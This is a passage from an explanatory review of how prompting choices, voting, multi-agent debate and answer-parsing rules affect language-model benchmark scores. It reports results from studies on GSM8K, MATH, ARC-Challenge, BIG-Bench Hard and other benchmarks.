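With the corrected script, the researchers tried seven ways of choosing the examples. On the stronger models, examples rarely beat the zero-shot prompt, and the gains were mostly tiny, around 0.2 points on GSM8K, or about three of 1,319 questions. Examples with solutions written by stronger models, Qwen2.5-Max and DeepSeek-R1, worked better than the traditional ones but rarely better than no examples. Replacing half the tokens in the examples with "XXX" usually made little difference.

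Cheng and colleagues' inference that strong models largely ignore the examples is probably too strong, because their own error counts show that examples changed which questions a model got right. Llama-3.1-8B made 183 errors on GSM8K without examples and 182 with eight, but only 91 of the missed questions were the same. Its accuracy was about 86% with either prompt, but it solved 93% of the questions with at least one of them. Some of that difference would appear with any second attempt, so it doesn't prove that the examples taught the model anything.

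Weaker models still benefited from worked examples. Llama-3.2-1B, one of the smallest tested, improved significantly, as did the older Llama-2-7B and Qwen-7B, but Qwen2.5-1.5B and Llama-3.2-3B did best without them. Newer models have probably seen so many worked solutions in training that a few more in the prompt add little. This evidence all comes from mathematics, though, where such training material is especially plentiful.

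### Seven open models under three prompts

Manik and Wang (2026), in *Unified Deployment-Aware Evaluation of Open Reasoning Language Models*, tested seven models with a zero-shot prompt, a "Let's think step by step" prompt and a prompt with worked examples. They ranked the models by a weighted score across four benchmarks, with 70% of the weight on mathematics. No model moved more than one place in the ranking when the prompt changed.

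Individual tasks were much less stable. These are some of the scores, in percent, on 238 questions per task:

| Task | Model | Zero-shot | Step by step | Reasoned examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH, easier levels | Qwen3-8B | 21.8 | 27.7 | 63.9 |
| | Phi-4-Mini-Reasoning | 25.2 | 22.3 | 39.1 |
| | Gemma-4-26B | 69.3 | 64.3 | 57.1 |
| GSM8K | Qwen3-8B | 79.0 | 79.0 | 81.9 |
| | Gemma-4-26B | 79.4 | 78.2 | 68.1 |
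| ARC-Challenge (school science) | Qwen3-8B | 44.5 | 34.0 | 52.5 |
| | Gemma-4-26B | 94.5 | 89.1 | 93.7 |

On MATH, Qwen3-8B rose from sixth place to third when the prompt contained examples, and Gemma-4-26B fell from first to fifth. The examples can't have taught Qwen3-8B any mathematics, because the problems were to add 7 and 8, square 3, and solve x + 2 = 5.

A more mundane cause may be the 1,024-token limit on replies. With examples, Qwen3-8B's average response time on MATH fell from 13.3 to 11.5 seconds, while Gemma-4-26B's rose from 14.1 to 23.5. The examples probably helped Qwen finish within the limit and caused more of Gemma's replies to be cut off.

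The names of the prompts are also misleading. On the mathematics tasks, all three prompts asked for up to four short steps of reasoning, so "zero-shot" did not mean direct answering. On the multiple-choice tasks, all three told the model to return one letter with no explanation, even when the prompt also contained "Let's think step by step". Manik and Wang report how often this left the marking script with no answer to read. For Gemma-4-26B on 500 questions from TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, the figures are:

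| | Zero-shot | Step by step | Reasoned examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 60.2% | 41.8% | 69.8% |
| No readable answer | 29.8% | 50.8% | 15.6% |
| Accuracy among readable answers | 85.8% | 85.0% | 82.7% |

The last row, accuracy among readable answers, is calculated from the other two and hardly changes. So the 28-point spread in accuracy comes mainly from whether the model produced an answer in the required form, although the readable answers may not be a fair sample of the questions.

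In a separate run on ARC-Challenge with four of the models, Manik and Wang replaced the contradictory instructions with ones that allowed a few steps of reasoning and asked for the answer on a marked final line. Average accuracy rose from 57.9% to 89.3% with the step-by-step prompt, and from 63.8% to 82.3% with examples. Examples therefore raised accuracy under the contradictory instructions but lowered it under the revised ones.

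### Answer positions in the examples

Multiple-choice examples can also push a model toward particular letters. If three out of four examples have the answer A, the model may learn to prefer A. Manik and Wang guarded against this in their final TruthfulQA runs by using four examples with the answers A, B, C and D, but they did not measure the effect of unbalanced examples. They did find a flaw in the test questions, because the right answer was A in all 500. Phi-4-Reasoning scored 99.6% on these questions zero-shot, and 10.0% after they shuffled the options.

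Better evidence on the examples themselves comes from Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models*. They ran MMLU, the broad multiple-choice exam, four times per prompt, with the right answer always at A, then always at B, and so on. The table gives the gap in points between a model's best and worst position:

| Model | No examples, direct answer | Five answer-only examples | Five reasoned examples |
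|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 15.3 | 56.9 | 5.5 |
| Qwen3-30B | 8.6 | 19.8 | 1.0 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 1.6 | 10.1 | 1.0 |
| Qwen3-32B | 7.8 | 3.4 | 1.1 |
| GPT-5.2 | 3.6 | 2.2 | 8.1 |

Answer-only examples made the bias much worse in three of the eight models tested and slightly reduced it in the other five. The researchers suggest that an uneven mix of answer letters in the examples may be the cause. They did not test this, though it would be easy to check by reordering the options in the examples. A benchmark that spreads its right answers evenly over the letters can hide the bias, because gains at one position offset losses at another.

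### When to use examples

Examples are most likely to help when a model is small or old, or when the marking rule expects an unusual format. They should also help when the question leaves the task unclear. In the sorting test by Madaan and colleagues, the question was only a list of digits, with nothing to indicate that the model should sort them. For the same reason, examples may also help with unfamiliar tasks, such as writing puzzles in a constraint language the model has rarely seen, though none of these experiments tests that directly.

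Even high-quality worked examples can lower the accuracy of reasoning models. In *From Harm to Help*, Wang, Liang and colleagues (2025) gave five of these models examples chosen for their similarity to each test question, with solutions by DeepSeek-R1. On AIME 2025, a mathematics competition, one example lowered accuracy by roughly 6 to 16 points and three lowered it by up to 35. On GPQA Diamond, a graduate-level science test, three examples lowered it by 4 to 8 points. The sizes of the AIME drops are uncertain because the test has only 30 problems, but every model did worse on both tests.

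One of the two explanations Wang and colleagues propose is that a model treats a similar problem as the same problem and copies steps from it. Their illustration is weak because the idea the model copied happens to be correct for the test question. The question was about arranging the digits 1 to 8 into a number divisible by 22, and the model took from an example the idea that two groups of digits each add up to 18.

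The other explanation is that a model fails to adapt the worked example's method to the problem. In one seating problem, no occupied chair could have both neighbouring chairs occupied. The example showed how to turn such a rule into a list of forbidden patterns, but the model misread the rule as forbidding any two adjacent chairs from being occupied.

Removing the examples before the model wrote its final answer recovered some of the lost accuracy. A longer procedure did better. The model compared the example with the new question, noted which ideas carried over, and then solved the question with only those notes in view. With this procedure, GPT-4.1, which is not a reasoning model, scored 48% on AIME, up from 34% with no examples. The procedure also makes the model write much more text before it answers, which may account for part of the gain.

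## Repeated sampling and discussion between agents

Since a model may answer the same question differently on a second try, a tester can ask several times and take a vote.

### Voting

Suppose a question has two options and a model picks the right one 60% of the time. If it answers five times independently, the majority is right whenever at least three answers are, which has a probability of

10 · 0.6³ · 0.4² + 5 · 0.6⁴ · 0.4 + 0.6⁵ ≈ 0.68

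If each answer has a 40% chance of being correct, the same calculation gives 0.32. Voting makes the model's most common answer more likely to be chosen, so on a question where that answer is wrong, a vote is wrong more often than a single answer.

In self-consistency, the model writes several chains of thought for the same prompt, and a program returns the most common final answer, ignoring the reasoning. With more than two options, the right answer can win without a majority. If a model picks the right answer 40% of the time and each of two wrong answers 30% of the time, voting over five solutions raises accuracy to about 45% (with ties broken at random), and voting over enough solutions would bring it close to 100%.

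These figures assume that each answer is an independent draw with the same chance of being right. Real questions differ in difficulty, and that shrinks the gain. All three models below average 60% on a two-option test:

| Chance of a right answer | One answer | Vote of five |
|---|---|---|
| 60% on every question | 60% | 68% |
| 80% on half the questions, 40% on the other half | 60% | 63% |
| 100% on six questions in ten, 0% on the rest | 60% | 60% |

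In the last row, the five answers always contain the same mistakes, so voting cannot correct them. Copies of one model share their training and prompt, so if a puzzle's wording leads the model to misread a swap once, it will probably misread it in most samples. When the correlation between any two answers being right is ρ, N answers are equivalent to about N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ) independent ones. At ρ = 0.5, five answers are equivalent to about 1.7 independent ones.

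The effect is easy to see on BIG-Bench Hard. Chen, Huang and Chen (2026), in *Diverge to Induce Prompting*, took votes over increasing numbers of zero-shot chains of thought from two open models:

| Answers per question | Llama 4 Scout | Llama 4 Maverick |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 77.7% | 83.6% |
| 3 | 82.6% | 85.0% |
| 5 | 84.4% | 85.5% |
| 10 | 84.2% | 85.5% |
| 20 | 84.2% | 86.1% |

Taking the most common of five answers raised Scout's accuracy by almost 7 points, but adding fifteen more answers didn't raise it further. On about one question in six, Scout's most common answer was wrong or in a form that wasn't counted as correct, so more votes could not fix the result.

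### How a debate works

A vote uses only the final answers. In a debate, the agents (usually copies of one model) also read each other's reasoning:

1. Each of N agents answers the question independently.
2. Each agent receives the question again, along with the other agents' latest replies.
3. Each agent writes a revised reply.
4. Steps 2 and 3 repeat for T rounds.
5. A vote over the last answers, or a judge, decides the final answer.

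With T = 0 this is just a vote. Otherwise it takes N(T + 1) replies, plus any judge, and the agents have to read far more text than they would alone. (Some papers count the independent answers as a round, so their "two rounds" means one revision.)

In the Claire puzzle, an agent that got the second swap wrong could compare its list of who holds what with another agent's list, find the line where they differ, and correct its own. The argument for debate over voting is that this could work even if most of the other agents had made the same mistake. It depends on the agents checking the reasoning.

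Other workflows give the agents different roles. Li, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *A Comprehensive Evaluation of LLM Reasoning*, define three common ones:

- Plan-and-execute: a planner writes the steps and an executor follows them.
- Reflection: one agent answers, and a reviser criticises the answer and then rewrites it.
- Adversarial debate: one agent defends an answer, another has to disagree, and a judge reads both sides and decides.

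Some systems add a moderator to draft proposals, choose who speaks next or decide when to stop, according to a taxonomy of 20 earlier studies in *Multi-Agent Large Language Models for Conversational Task-Solving* (Becker, 2024). The stopping point matters because long discussions tend to wander from the task's requirements, which Becker calls problem drift. In Becker's experiments, longer discussions lowered performance on every task except strategic question answering, which needs several steps of inference.

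### Early results

Du, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Improving Factuality and Reasoning in Language Models through Multiagent Debate*, ran debates between three copies of gpt-3.5-turbo, mostly over two rounds. They used 100 arithmetic expressions, such as 12 + 15 × 21 + 0 − 3 × 27, and 100 school mathematics problems from GSM8K. They also reported what a vote without any debate achieved:

| | Arithmetic | GSM8K |
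|---|---|---|
| One agent | 67.0% | 77.0% |
| One agent that reviews its own answer | 72.1% | 75.0% |
| Vote without debate | 69.0% | 81.0% |
| Debate | 81.8% | 85.0% |

On GSM8K, the vote alone produced half the gain. The other half was four problems out of 100, well within the noise. The arithmetic result is stronger because debate beat the vote by almost 13 points, although the debating agents also wrote at least twice as many replies.

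In some transcripts, agents do seem to correct their mistakes. One problem asks for the total number of gems in a chest that holds 175 diamonds, 35 fewer rubies than diamonds, and twice as many emeralds as rubies. One agent answered 225 and the other gave the correct answer, 595. After reading the second agent's solution, the first corrected its number of rubies but still miscounted the emeralds and answered 560. It reached 595 a round later. Du and colleagues also found problems where every agent started with a wrong answer and the debate still ended with the right one, which a vote over the first answers could not have produced. But agents also agreed on wrong answers and then confidently affirmed them. Prompts that made the agents more stubborn slowed agreement and improved the final answers.

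A year later, a broader comparison by Smit, Grinsztajn and colleagues (2024), *Should we be going MAD?*, tested several debate systems on seven datasets with GPT-3.5 and found that they did not reliably beat self-consistency or other ways of combining separate answers. The results depended heavily on settings such as the number of rounds and how readily agents agreed. Adversarial debate ended with lower accuracy than its first agent had at the start, because the opposing agent has to disagree even when the first answer is right. Changing the prompts to encourage more agreement helped a lot, and one debate system tuned this way beat every method without debate.

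### Discussion compared with a better prompt

An agent in a debate sees other agents' solutions to the question, and a model given a few-shot prompt also sees solved problems, so perhaps one can replace the other. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Rethinking the Bounds of LLM Reasoning* by using the same range of prompts for single agents and for discussions between agents, all with ChatGPT-3.5.

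Their main test was FOLIO-wiki, 460 logic problems in which the model reads some premises and decides whether a statement is true, false or unknown. Besides debate and adversarial debate, they tested a group discussion of their own design. In it, six agents split into groups, read full explanations from their own group but only answers from the others, and then vote. A further agent, the "secretary", settles ties. These are the scores in percent:

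| Added to the question | One agent | Debate, 3 agents | Debate, 6 agents | Group discussion, 6 agents | Adversarial, 3 agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 70.2 | 70.0 | 69.1 | 73.3 | 64.1 |
| Task description | 73.3 | 75.7 | 76.3 | 74.1 | 74.1 |
| Answer format | 71.3 | 72.0 | 71.7 | 73.9 | 68.9 |
| Description and format | 73.9 | 70.2 | 70.0 | 71.1 | 72.0 |
| Description, format and a solved example | 76.1 | 75.7 | 74.8 | 77.4 | 74.1 |

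When the prompt contained only the question, the best discussion beat the single agent by 3 points, or 14 problems. With the full prompt, which included an example that cited a labelled premise at every step, the lead was 1.3 points, or six problems. The 95% interval on each score is about 4 points either way, and choosing the best of four discussions biases the comparison toward discussion. Giving a single agent the full prompt raised its score by 5.9 points, more than any discussion did.

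Wang and colleagues conclude that discussion beats a single agent only when the prompt has no solved example, which doesn't quite fit their own table. With a task description and an answer format but no example, the single agent beat all four discussions. The example added only 2.2 points of the single agent's 5.9-point gain, and the description and format added the rest. The description helped because the model otherwise confused "false" with "unknown", and six agents that all share that confusion are unlikely to correct one another.

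Wang and colleagues then added 100 problems each from GSM8K and ECQA, a test of everyday knowledge. The averages over the three tasks were:

| | Question only | With a solved example |
|---|---|---|
| One agent | 67.4% | 75.4% |
| Debate, 3 agents | 71.7% | 73.9% |
| Debate, 6 agents | 69.4% | 72.3% |
| Group discussion, 6 agents | 70.8% | 74.5% |
| Adversarial debate, 3 agents | 63.4% | 70.0% |

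(The paper reports 75.63% for the single agent with an example, but its three scores average 75.36%.) The fuller prompt raised the single agent by 8 points and the three-agent debate by only 2, so the benefits of a fuller prompt and of debate overlap considerably. The single agent's narrow lead in the right-hand column comes entirely from ECQA, where it got 67 questions right and the group discussion got 63. On the other two tasks, the group discussion did as well or better. At most, these scores show that the single agent and the group discussion perform about equally well.

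Discussions sometimes failed on problems that a single agent solved, and Wang and colleagues identify two ways this happened. In a judge mistake, the agents disagree and the judge picks a wrong answer even though a right one was available. In wrong answer propagation, an agent starts with the right answer, reads the others' replies and switches to a wrong one. Propagation was more common, and it could happen even when most agents started out right.

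### Separating the vote from the debate

Since a debate usually ends in a vote, its gain may come from the vote alone. Choi, Zhu and Li (2025), in *Debate or Vote*, measured the two parts separately by taking a vote among five agents before any debate and comparing it with nine versions of debate. The versions differed in the number of rounds and in which agents could read which replies. These are averages over seven benchmarks:

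| | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| One agent | 72.1% | 62.0% |
| Vote without debate | 76.9% | 72.4% |
| Best version of debate | 73.8% | 69.9% |

Debate usually scored higher than a single agent but lower than voting. On an arithmetic task, however, it scored lower than both: five Qwen agents scored 99% by voting and 67% after three rounds in which each read all the others' replies, while a single agent scored 81%. Debate sometimes beat voting. On CommonsenseQA, for example, Qwen scored 85.7% after debating and 83.0% by voting.

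Choi and colleagues explain the general pattern with a simple model. Each agent gives every option a weight and picks one with a probability proportional to its weight. After each round, it adds 1 to an option's weight for every agent that chose it. Suppose five agents all start with a weight of 3 on the right answer and 2 on a wrong one, so that each has a 60% chance of being right. On average, three agents will choose the right answer and two the wrong one. The new weights are then 6 and 4, so each agent still has a 60% chance of being right. Luck can raise or lower this chance in any given round, but its expected value stays the same, which makes it what mathematicians call a martingale.

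The example also suggests why a vote after debate can be less accurate than one before it. The agents have all read the same five answers, so a set that is by chance unusually good or bad raises or lowers every agent's chance of being right, and their errors become more alike. Here, a vote on the first answers is right 68.3% of the time, and a vote after one round of debate is right 66.7% of the time.

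The key assumption is that agents only count answers. If agents could tell sound arguments from bad ones, they would give the sound ones more weight, and the group would move toward the correct answer. Choi and colleagues simulated the ideal case by freezing an agent's answer as soon as it was right. After five rounds, Qwen's average accuracy rose from about 71% to 83%, well above that of a majority vote. No real system can do this, because it requires knowing the right answers. When agents instead kept any answer that matched the previous round's majority, average accuracy after two rounds was 76.3%, about the same as voting on the initial answers.

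*Efficient Multi-Agent Reasoning via Confidence-Guided Adaptive Debate* (2026) discusses the martingale result alongside a rival theory by Hu and colleagues, which uses different assumptions. They treat debate as inference about a hidden concept behind the replies and prove that debate can beat the initial vote under certain conditions. Theory alone therefore can't determine whether debate helps, because that depends on how agents respond to the arguments they read.

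### Whether agents correct each other

Wu, Li and Li (2025), in *Can LLM Agents Really Debate?*, looked at this directly with logic puzzles about knights, who always tell the truth, knaves, who always lie, and spies, who may do either. Here is a small one with exactly one spy:

> Violet states that the number of spies is odd. Uma states that Violet is lying. Xavier states that exactly one of Violet and Xavier is a knave.

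One is an odd number, so Violet is telling the truth and Uma is lying. If Xavier were telling the truth, he would have to be the knave, but knaves never tell the truth. So Xavier is lying too, and it is false that exactly one of Violet and Xavier is a knave. Xavier must be the spy, which makes Uma a knave and Violet a knight.

Three agents, by default from three different model families, first assigned a role to every player. They then went through the players one at a time, arguing about each player and revising their full solutions. A vote on each player's role decided the outcome, and GPT-5 stepped in where the vote reached no consensus. A puzzle counted as solved only if every role was right:

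| | 4 players | 6 players | 8 players |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vote before debate | 17.3% | 6.0% | 3.3% |
| Vote after debate | 69.3% | 46.7% | 36.0% |
| Average agent before debate | 35.3% | 27.1% | 22.7% |
| Average agent after debate | 77.1% | 55.6% | 44.9% |

The gains are very large, but the top row is an odd baseline because the vote before the debate did much worse than the average agent. Voting on each player separately can combine parts of incompatible solutions, and three agents can propose three different roles for the same player. The bottom two rows avoid these problems and still show a gain of 42 points on the smallest puzzles.

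Extra computation could account for much of that. Wu and colleagues first prompted agents to keep their explanations under 100 words. During the debate, each agent then wrote nine more replies on a four-player puzzle and 17 more on an eight-player one. The study had no comparison in which an agent reconsidered each player in turn without hearing from the others, so it can't separate the effect of discussion from that of additional reasoning.

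In the same study, an agent that started a discussion round in a correct majority ended it with the right answer more than 97% of the time. When the majority was wrong, agents in it recovered in 34.4% of cases for Gemini 2.5 Flash, 30.0% for GPT-5 mini and as little as 3.6% for the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite. Such recoveries were rare, but they had the strongest positive association with final accuracy on a puzzle.

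Across 745 debates, the accuracy of the first answers best predicted final accuracy. Early disagreement also predicted a better result, while a second pass through the debate made no clear difference. Larger teams did better too, but Wu and colleagues enlarged the team by adding the strongest available model, so team size may not explain the improvement.

They also had DeepSeek-R1 rate the arguments. Agents that followed the well-rated ones ended up right more than 90% of the time, while in most cases agents that did not were right less than 55% of the time. DeepSeek-R1 was given the solution, so its ratings may partly reflect whether an argument pointed to the right answer.

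### Workflows and their costs

The choice of workflow can matter more than the decision to use several agents. Li, Yu and colleagues compared four workflows on Pangu-7B, an open model whose built-in reasoning can be switched off. The benchmarks were GSM-Hard (a harder version of GSM8K), ARC-Challenge (school science) and HumanEval (short programming problems):

| | GSM-Hard | ARC-Challenge | HumanEval |
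|---|---|---|---|
| One agent, reasoning off | 61.7% | 86.9% | 84.1% |
| Plan-and-execute | 63.4% | 79.4% | 92.7% |
| Reflection | 67.8% | 91.8% | 89.0% |
| Debate | 62.1% | 90.3% | 85.4% |
| Adversarial debate | 48.4% | 82.5% | 78.7% |
| One agent, reasoning on | 65.9% | 90.0% | 95.7% |

All four workflows ran with the model's own reasoning turned off. Reflection helped on every benchmark, and planning helped most with code but hurt on science questions. Turning reasoning on helped about as much as the best workflow. Li and colleagues report one workflow per benchmark with reasoning already on, and the changes were small and mixed: −1.4 points for planning on GSM-Hard, +1.5 for debate on ARC-Challenge and −4.3 for reflection on HumanEval.

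Some of the gains with reasoning off may come from ordinary chain of thought, because the reflection and debate prompts included instructions to think or reason step by step, while the researchers describe their general setting as zero-shot with no additional prompting.

Token use also differed widely between workflows. On ARC-Challenge, reflection was the most accurate workflow and one of those that used the fewest tokens. Debates sometimes used about 70,000 tokens on a single question. Runs that ended in a wrong answer tended to use many tokens, probably because hard questions cause both long discussions and mistakes.

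Debate added little on MuSR, the collection of stories that includes the object-placement puzzles. Eo, Moon and colleagues (2025), in *Debate Only When Necessary*, used 756 questions from its murder mysteries, object placements and team assignments. They reported one score for all three kinds, so object tracking has no separate figure here. They also tested selective debate, which starts a debate only if the first agent's confidence is low:

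| Model | One agent | Vote of nine | Debate, six replies | Adversarial debate | Selective debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 43.0% | 44.7% | 44.6% | 32.4% | 45.5% |
| Ministral-8B | 51.1% | 48.2% | 48.5% | 28.7% | 53.7% |
| GPT-4o mini | 55.8% | 55.9% | 57.3% | 43.2% | 57.1% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 56.3% | 58.2% | 57.3% | 51.2% | 57.8% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 57.8% | 58.3% | 58.7% | 49.1% | 59.4% |

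Each score has a 95% interval of about ±3.5 points, so only the losses from adversarial debate are large enough to distinguish from noise. The vote is also weaker than it should be, because Eo and colleagues report setting the temperature to 0, which makes nine replies to the same prompt nearly identical.

Selective debate scored highest for three of the five models, but debate can't explain most of its gain with Llama-3.3-70B. With that model, it averaged 1.02 replies per question. A debate adds five replies, so it must have held debates on only about three of the 756 questions, yet it got 11 more right than the single agent. A different prompt or chance variation must explain most of that difference, and may well explain some of the other differences.

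### Giving one agent the same budget

A fair comparison gives the single agent as many tokens as the group. Tran and Kiela (2026), in *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, did this for the reasoning tokens, which exclude prompts and final answers. They used two sets of questions that require combining several facts, and four models from the Qwen, DeepSeek and Gemini families. In their sequential system, a planner splits the question into steps, one agent works on each step and passes on its result, and another agent combines the results. In their ensemble, several agents answer separately and a judge picks one answer. The table gives average accuracy:

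| Cap on reasoning tokens | One agent | Sequential | Debate | Ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 29.0% | 36.4% | 37.0% | 28.0% |
| 500 | 39.0% | 37.6% | 38.0% | 31.0% |
| 1,000 | 41.8% | 37.9% | 38.8% | 33.3% |
| 2,000 | 42.1% | 38.9% | 40.3% | 37.2% |
| 5,000 | 42.7% | 38.6% | 42.0% | 41.1% |
| 10,000 | 42.6% | 38.7% | 42.0% | 42.0% |

At 100 tokens, no system produced useful reasoning. From 500 tokens upward, the single agent had the highest average, but its lead over debate was less than a point at the largest budgets. Debate doesn't seem to do harm here, but its results don't justify the extra complexity. Gemini 2.5 Pro is a partial exception. On the harder question set with a cap of 5,000 tokens, it scored 47.0% with debate and 41.9% alone. A longer prompt, with an instruction to weigh several interpretations before answering, raised the single agent's score to 45.5%, closing most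 of the gap.

The budgets were upper limits, and the single agents often stopped well short of them. With a 1,000-token cap, Gemini 2.5 Flash typically showed fewer than 300 tokens of reasoning when working alone and around 500 in the sequential system. If anything, this strengthens the case for the single agent.

Tran and Kiela also give a theoretical argument. Let Y be the right answer, C everything a single agent can see, and M the messages that agents pass on after reading C. Since M comes from C, it can't hold more information about Y than C does:

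I(Y; C) ≥ I(Y; M)

This is the data processing inequality, so an ideal reader of C would do at least as well as an ideal reader of M. But real models are not ideal readers. The text of the Claire puzzle already determines the answer, so a written chain of thought adds no information by this measure, yet it can greatly raise accuracy. The inequality does capture the risk that a summary drops something important.

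It also suggests that several agents might do better when a single agent can't make good use of all the text it receives. Tran and Kiela tested this by corrupting the text given to Qwen3-30B. The single agent was ahead when 30% of the tokens were replaced at random, but the sequential system was clearly better at 70%. Adding irrelevant sentences never put the sequential system ahead, so its advantage may be limited to badly damaged text.

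One agent can also explore several approaches without discussion. In Chen, Huang and Chen's method, a model lists five approaches to a question, turns each into a draft plan, merges the drafts into one plan and then answers. On BIG-Bench Hard, this beat ordinary zero-shot chain of thought for all 20 models and settings, by 0.6 to 6.7 points. Models that already reason by default, such as o4-mini, gained less, around 2 points.

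Chen and colleagues compared their method with voting, using nearly the same number of tokens. On Llama 4 Scout, their method scored 84.5% with 2,261 tokens per question, against 82.6% with 2,026 tokens for a vote of three. On Llama 4 Maverick, it scored 86.2% with 2,185 tokens, against 85.0% with 2,125. The variety of approaches seems to explain little of the improvement, because with one approach instead of five, Scout still scored 83.7% and Maverick 87.0%. Most of the improvement came from making a plan before answering, and the researchers note that the method also helped Scout keep to the required answer format.

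### What a multi-agent gain shows

If a group of agents outscores one agent that answers once, the cause may be extra computation, a wider range of attempts or real correction. Testers can tell these apart by adding three comparisons on the same questions: one agent with the group's total token budget, a vote over as many independent answers as the group wrote, and agents that revise their own answers without seeing anyone else's. Only a gain over all three is good evidence that the discussion helped. None of the studies above includes all three comparisons.

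An easier check is to count changed answers, as Eo and colleagues did on StrategyQA, a set of yes-or-no questions that take several steps of inference. When the debating agents were copies of one model, 40 to 50% of the changed answers went from wrong to right and the rest went from right to wrong, so debate brought no net improvement, much as the martingale model predicts. When the agents were three different models, 69% of the changes were corrections. These percentages are rough because the test had only 229 questions, but they fit the idea that debate helps more when the agents have different weaknesses. Du and colleagues saw something similar in 2023 on just 20 problems, of which Bard solved 11 alone, ChatGPT solved 14 alone and the two solved 17 by debating.

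When combining different models raises the score on a capability test, the score does not measure any one model's ability. In experiments by Wang and colleagues, for example, Bard did better after reading solutions from Gemini Pro, a stronger model, but that result is evidence about the pair. A vote among copies of one model is easier to interpret. If voting raises the score, the model was already giving the right answer more often than any other on some questions that a single attempt got wrong.

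All these experiments used small groups, usually of two to six agents, so their results may not carry over to much larger teams.

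## Wording, answer extraction and output limits

A model can work out the right answer and still be marked wrong. Several steps come between its reasoning and its score, and the final percentage doesn't show whether the model answered wrongly or one of those steps failed.

### From the reply to the mark

Suppose a model has worked out that Claire ends up with the blue ball, which is option B.

A chat model's prompt first goes through a chat template, which is code that adds special markers to show where each speaker's turn begins and ends. Developers train chat models on conversations that contain these markers. If a tester leaves them out, the model gets text in a layout that was rare in its training, and it may continue that text like a document instead of answering. Older models tended to do this anyway. Kojima and colleagues cut off the output of most of their models at the next "Q:"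 because the models would otherwise write more questions and answers.

The answer request is the phrase that sets the form of the answer, and the parser is the program that picks the answer out of the reply. If the model replies "Claire has the blue ball", Kojima and colleagues' rule of taking the first capital letter picks the C in "Claire" and records option C, green, instead of blue. The rule can also give the model undeserved credit. When text-davinci-002 ended its reasoning on a question about getting in shape with "B, C, and D", the rule took B, the right answer.

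When a question has no option letters, the marking rule compares the reply with a stored answer. Under strict exact match, "blue" and "the blue ball" count as different answers, and so do 1/2 and 0.5.

The token limit can end a reply before any answer appears. In *Don't Train It, Write It*, Qwen2.5-1.5B added long numbers step by step with a limit of 1,536 tokens. It scored 0% on 20-digit sums, but 19 of its 20 replies never reached a final answer, so the score mostly reflects the limit. Kojima and colleagues allowed only 128 tokens, but they reduced the effect by using a second prompt to ask for the answer. In one printed example, the reasoning breaks off in mid-sentence and the model still gives the right number after the second prompt. A written solution to a seven-object tracking puzzle would hardly have fitted in 128 tokens, since it needs eight lines with seven names and colours each.

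### Yes-or-no questions at 13%

Kojima and colleagues ran their tests with two answer requests, one that named the expected format and one that didn't. These are text-davinci-002's scores on two yes-or-no tasks (in the step-by-step rows, the request began with "Therefore"):

| | "The answer (Yes or No) is" | "The answer is" |
|---|---|---|
| StrategyQA, direct answer | 12.7% | 54.3% |
| StrategyQA, step by step | 54.8% | 52.3% |
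| Coin flip, direct answer | 12.8% | 53.8% |
| Coin flip, step by step | 91.4% | 87.8% |

Guessing "yes" or "no" should get about half of these questions right. To score 12.7% through bad reasoning, the model would have to find the right answer 87% of the time and then state the opposite. It is much more likely that most replies contained neither "yes" nor "no" in a form the parser could read. If the readable replies were correct as often as replies to the plain request, only about 23% of the StrategyQA replies and 24% of the coin-flip replies were readable. It is unclear why the more explicit request did worse.

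The choice of request also changes how much step-by-step prompting appears to help. On StrategyQA, it raises accuracy by 42 points with the first request but lowers it by 2 with the second. On coin flips, it raises accuracy by 79 points with the first and 34 with the second.

The plain request isn't always better, either. On multiple-choice questions about dates, direct answers scored 49.3% when the request named the option letters and 33.6% when it didn't, perhaps because the model then wrote a date instead of a letter. Accuracy on three-object tracking hardly changed (31.3% with the letters named, 29.7% without), so its near-chance result for direct answers doesn't seem to depend on the request.

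### Scoring by option probability

A tester can do without a parser by never letting the model write. In likelihood scoring, the software appends each option to the prompt in turn and adds up the log probabilities that the model assigns to the option's tokens:

score(o) = (1/|o|) · Σ log P(oₜ | prompt, o₁ … oₜ₋₁)

where |o| is the option's length. The option with the highest score counts as the model's answer. The Open LLM Leaderboard v2 marked BIG-Bench Hard in this way. The method is cheap, and it always returns an answer.

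Likelihood scoring also leaves no room for written reasoning, because the first token after the prompt already belongs to an option, so it is in effect direct answering. In *Don't Train It, Write It*, Qwen2.5-1.5B scored 52.0% in a single pass on web_of_lies, a BIG-Bench Hard task about who is lying, and 83.6% with a chain of thought. On object tracking, the same model stayed within 5 points of chance even when it reasoned in steps, so likelihood scoring did little to understate its accuracy there.

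The method's other weakness is that it compares only the listed strings. Suppose the model gives a 60% probability to "blue" as its next word, 3% to "(C)" and 2% to "(B)". If it wrote its own answer, it would most likely be right, but likelihood scoring records C. A small difference in probability between letters can decide the mark even when the model is unlikely to write a letter at all. One remedy is to let the model reason first and then compare the options' probabilities, as Ding and colleagues did with Qwen3.5-27B.

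### Formatting and paraphrase

Some changes of wording alter the reasoning itself. Kojima and colleagues tested 16 sentences at the start of the reply on MultiArith. Accuracy was 78.7% with "Let's think step by step", 57.5% with "Let's think", and 18.8% with "Don't think. Just feel.", which was about the same as with no added sentence.

The effects of prompt changes that should be harmless are harder to explain. Sclar and colleagues (2023) and Mizrahi and colleagues (2024), among others, reported that paraphrasing a prompt or changing its layout could shift accuracy and even change how models ranked. Many researchers came to see this as a basic weakness of language models.

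Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Flaw or Artifact?*, argue that much of the apparent sensitivity to prompt wording comes from how answers are marked. They ran seven models on six benchmarks with 12 prompt templates each, using GPT-4o to write the paraphrases. Where they could, they marked the answers twice, once with the usual automatic rules (likelihood scoring for multiple choice) and once with a language model as judge. The judge, Gemini 2.0 Flash, was given the question, the right answer and the model's reply, and decided whether the reply meant the same as the right answer.

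On ARC-Challenge, the school science test, Gemma-2-9B scored anywhere from 25% to 90% under likelihood scoring, depending on the template. Under the judge it averaged 90.3%, with a standard deviation of 0.5 points. The ranking of models became steadier as well. In this table, 1 means that every template ranks the models in the same order:

| | Automatic rules | Judge |
|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge | 0.30 | 0.92 |
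| OpenbookQA (science facts) | 0.42 | 0.74 |
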